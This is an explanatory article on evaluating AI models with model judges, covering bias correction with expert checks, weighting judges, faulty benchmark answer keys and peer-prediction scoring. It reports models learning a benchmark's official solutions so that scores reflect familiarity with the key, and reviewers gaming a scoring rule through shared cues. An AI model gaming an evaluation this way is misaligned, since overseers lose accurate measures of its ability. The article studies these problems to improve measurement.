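The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is probably about 11 points too high. Experts working without the judge would need to check about 350 answers to match the corrected estimate's precision.

The method can give the judge less influence if its grades are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies J by a number λ in both terms. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's grades from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the expert checks alone.

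According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of checks saved is roughly R², the proportion of the variation in true grades that the judge's grades explain. A judge whose grades explain half the variation roughly halves the number of checks needed. This rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 checked answers.

The correction applies to an average and doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts were wrong. To compare two models, an organiser has to check answers from each. Suppose the judge passes 80% of both models' answers but overrates the more polished model by 11 points and the other by 3. Correcting each separately gives the polished model 69% and the other 77%. A pooled correction of 7 points would leave them tied at 73%.

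*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many groups at once. It adjusts a judge's stated confidence to match the results within each group, such as answers from models in the judge's own family.

The method also depends on the experts recording whether an answer is true. If they record which answer they like instead, the formula will give a precise estimate of approval rather than accuracy.

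### Screening and weighting judges

An organiser can also use known-answer questions to decide which judges to trust. Suppose the organiser of a leaderboard gives each voter ten pairs with known answers and keeps only the voters who get at least eight right. Someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, but someone who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, the guesser's chance falls to 2% and the better voter's rises to 80%.

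Most visitors to a public leaderboard don't vote often enough to be tested against known answers. In the Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of users had cast at least 25 votes. Model judges are easier to test because they can answer thousands of questions.

Once the organiser knows how accurate each judge is, they can weight the judges' verdicts. If judges make independent errors and each is right with probability a, the best weight for a yes-or-no verdict is ln[a/(1 − a)]. A judge with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 1.39 and one with 60% gets 0.41, so the better judge can outvote three of the weaker ones. If the weaker judges all favour long answers, their errors are not independent and their combined weight should be even lower.

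The test pairs should cross polish with correctness. Otherwise, a judge who follows polish may pass the screening and gain weight.

Testing whether human experts state their uncertainty correctly takes more questions, as the debate about the classical model illustrates. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) examined the common practice of comparing an expert's stated confidence with the share of their ranges that contain the truth. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 80% ranges has only a 30% chance of being right on exactly eight of ten questions, and a 14% chance on exactly 40 of 50. Demanding an exact match therefore becomes less useful as the number of questions grows. The paper's alternative accepts small deviations, but it may still need too many questions to be practical.

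### Unrepresentative questions and faulty answer keys

Judges that are accurate on one kind of question may not be accurate on another. Under the Arena-Hard instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the correct answer in 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of coding pairs. Neither figure is much evidence of how well it can judge medical advice. Testing judges on a random sample of real questions avoids this problem, but only if experts can establish the answer to every question in the sample.

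The experts' answers may also be wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels in a set of pairs name the wrong answer as correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. A perfect judge would score 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would score 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. Wrong labels therefore lower the scores of better judges more.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They first thought Astra had got several of them wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had written those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had solved 49 of the 50.

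Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, so an organiser should also recheck some answers marked right. The risk was small in this case because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and a model was unlikely to make the same mistake as the expert.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found similar faults in six widely used physics tests. Physicists reviewed answers that the tests had marked wrong. In the three tests drawn from public sources, faulty questions, keys or grading software caused 148 of 152 such cases. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

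Faulty grading also affected the ranking. On one of these tests, PHYBench, the scores before and after correction were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last place to first, though the corrected scores are close. The audit may have favoured it slightly, because on this test the physicists reviewed only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. They removed the faulty ones, but faulty questions that had counted against only the other models stayed in the test.

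Software tests can be faulty answer keys too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%), had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended using a different benchmark.

OpenAI also found that models can learn the benchmark's solutions in training. This problem and the flawed tests can reinforce each other. A model that solves a task in its own way may fail a flawed test, while one that has memorised the official solution passes, so the score reflects familiarity with the answer key more than the ability to write working code.

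### Questions without a known answer

Some questions have no answer that anyone can check yet. Organisers could reward judges for agreeing with one another, but this encourages them to report whatever most others will report. *Peer-prediction scoring* tries to avoid this by rewarding a report for how much it improves the prediction of someone else's report:

score = ln [ P(second report, given the first) / P(second report) ]

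Suppose 10% of bridge designs have a fault. Each reviewer runs an independent test that flags 80% of faulty designs and 20% of sound ones, so each test flags 26% of all designs. If the first reviewer's test flags a design, the chance that the second reviewer's test also flags it rises to 38%.

If reviewers are rewarded simply for agreeing, the first reviewer should hide the flag, because "no flag" has a 62% chance of matching the second reviewer's report. Under peer-prediction scoring, reporting the flag earns 0.037 on average, while hiding it earns −0.036. The honest report scores higher even though the second reviewer will probably disagree, because agreement on a rare result earns more than agreement on a common one.

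*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on three sizes of Llama 3.1 across 85 subject areas, with the small model Mistral 7B as the "expert". Larger models got higher scores, and scores rose with accuracy across subjects. The study used model size as a stand-in for the quality of reasoning, so the first result is indirect evidence. The models also came from one family and may share mistakes, so their answers could predict each other even when wrong.

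The bridge example works because the design itself is the only thing the two reviewers' results have in common. Reputation can also link their results. Suppose half the designs come from famous firms, and both reviewers approve all of those and flag all the others without running any tests. Once the scoring system has learned this pattern, each report raises the probability of the other from 50% to 100%. Each report then scores ln 2, or about 0.69, while honest testing scores only about 0.01 on average.

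Blinding removes this incentive if the reviewers can't identify the firm in some other way. Alternatively, the scoring system can use the firm's name to make its initial prediction. It would then predict both reports perfectly from the name alone, so the reviewers would earn nothing for repeating what the name implied.

Both remedies work only for influences that the organiser knows about. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), models rank one another's answers without names and in random order, but they may still share a preference for length or a false belief. Before using peer prediction on open questions, an organiser could test it on crossed pairs with known answers. If judges that favour polished answers score higher than judges that favour correct ones, the method is rewarding a shared taste.
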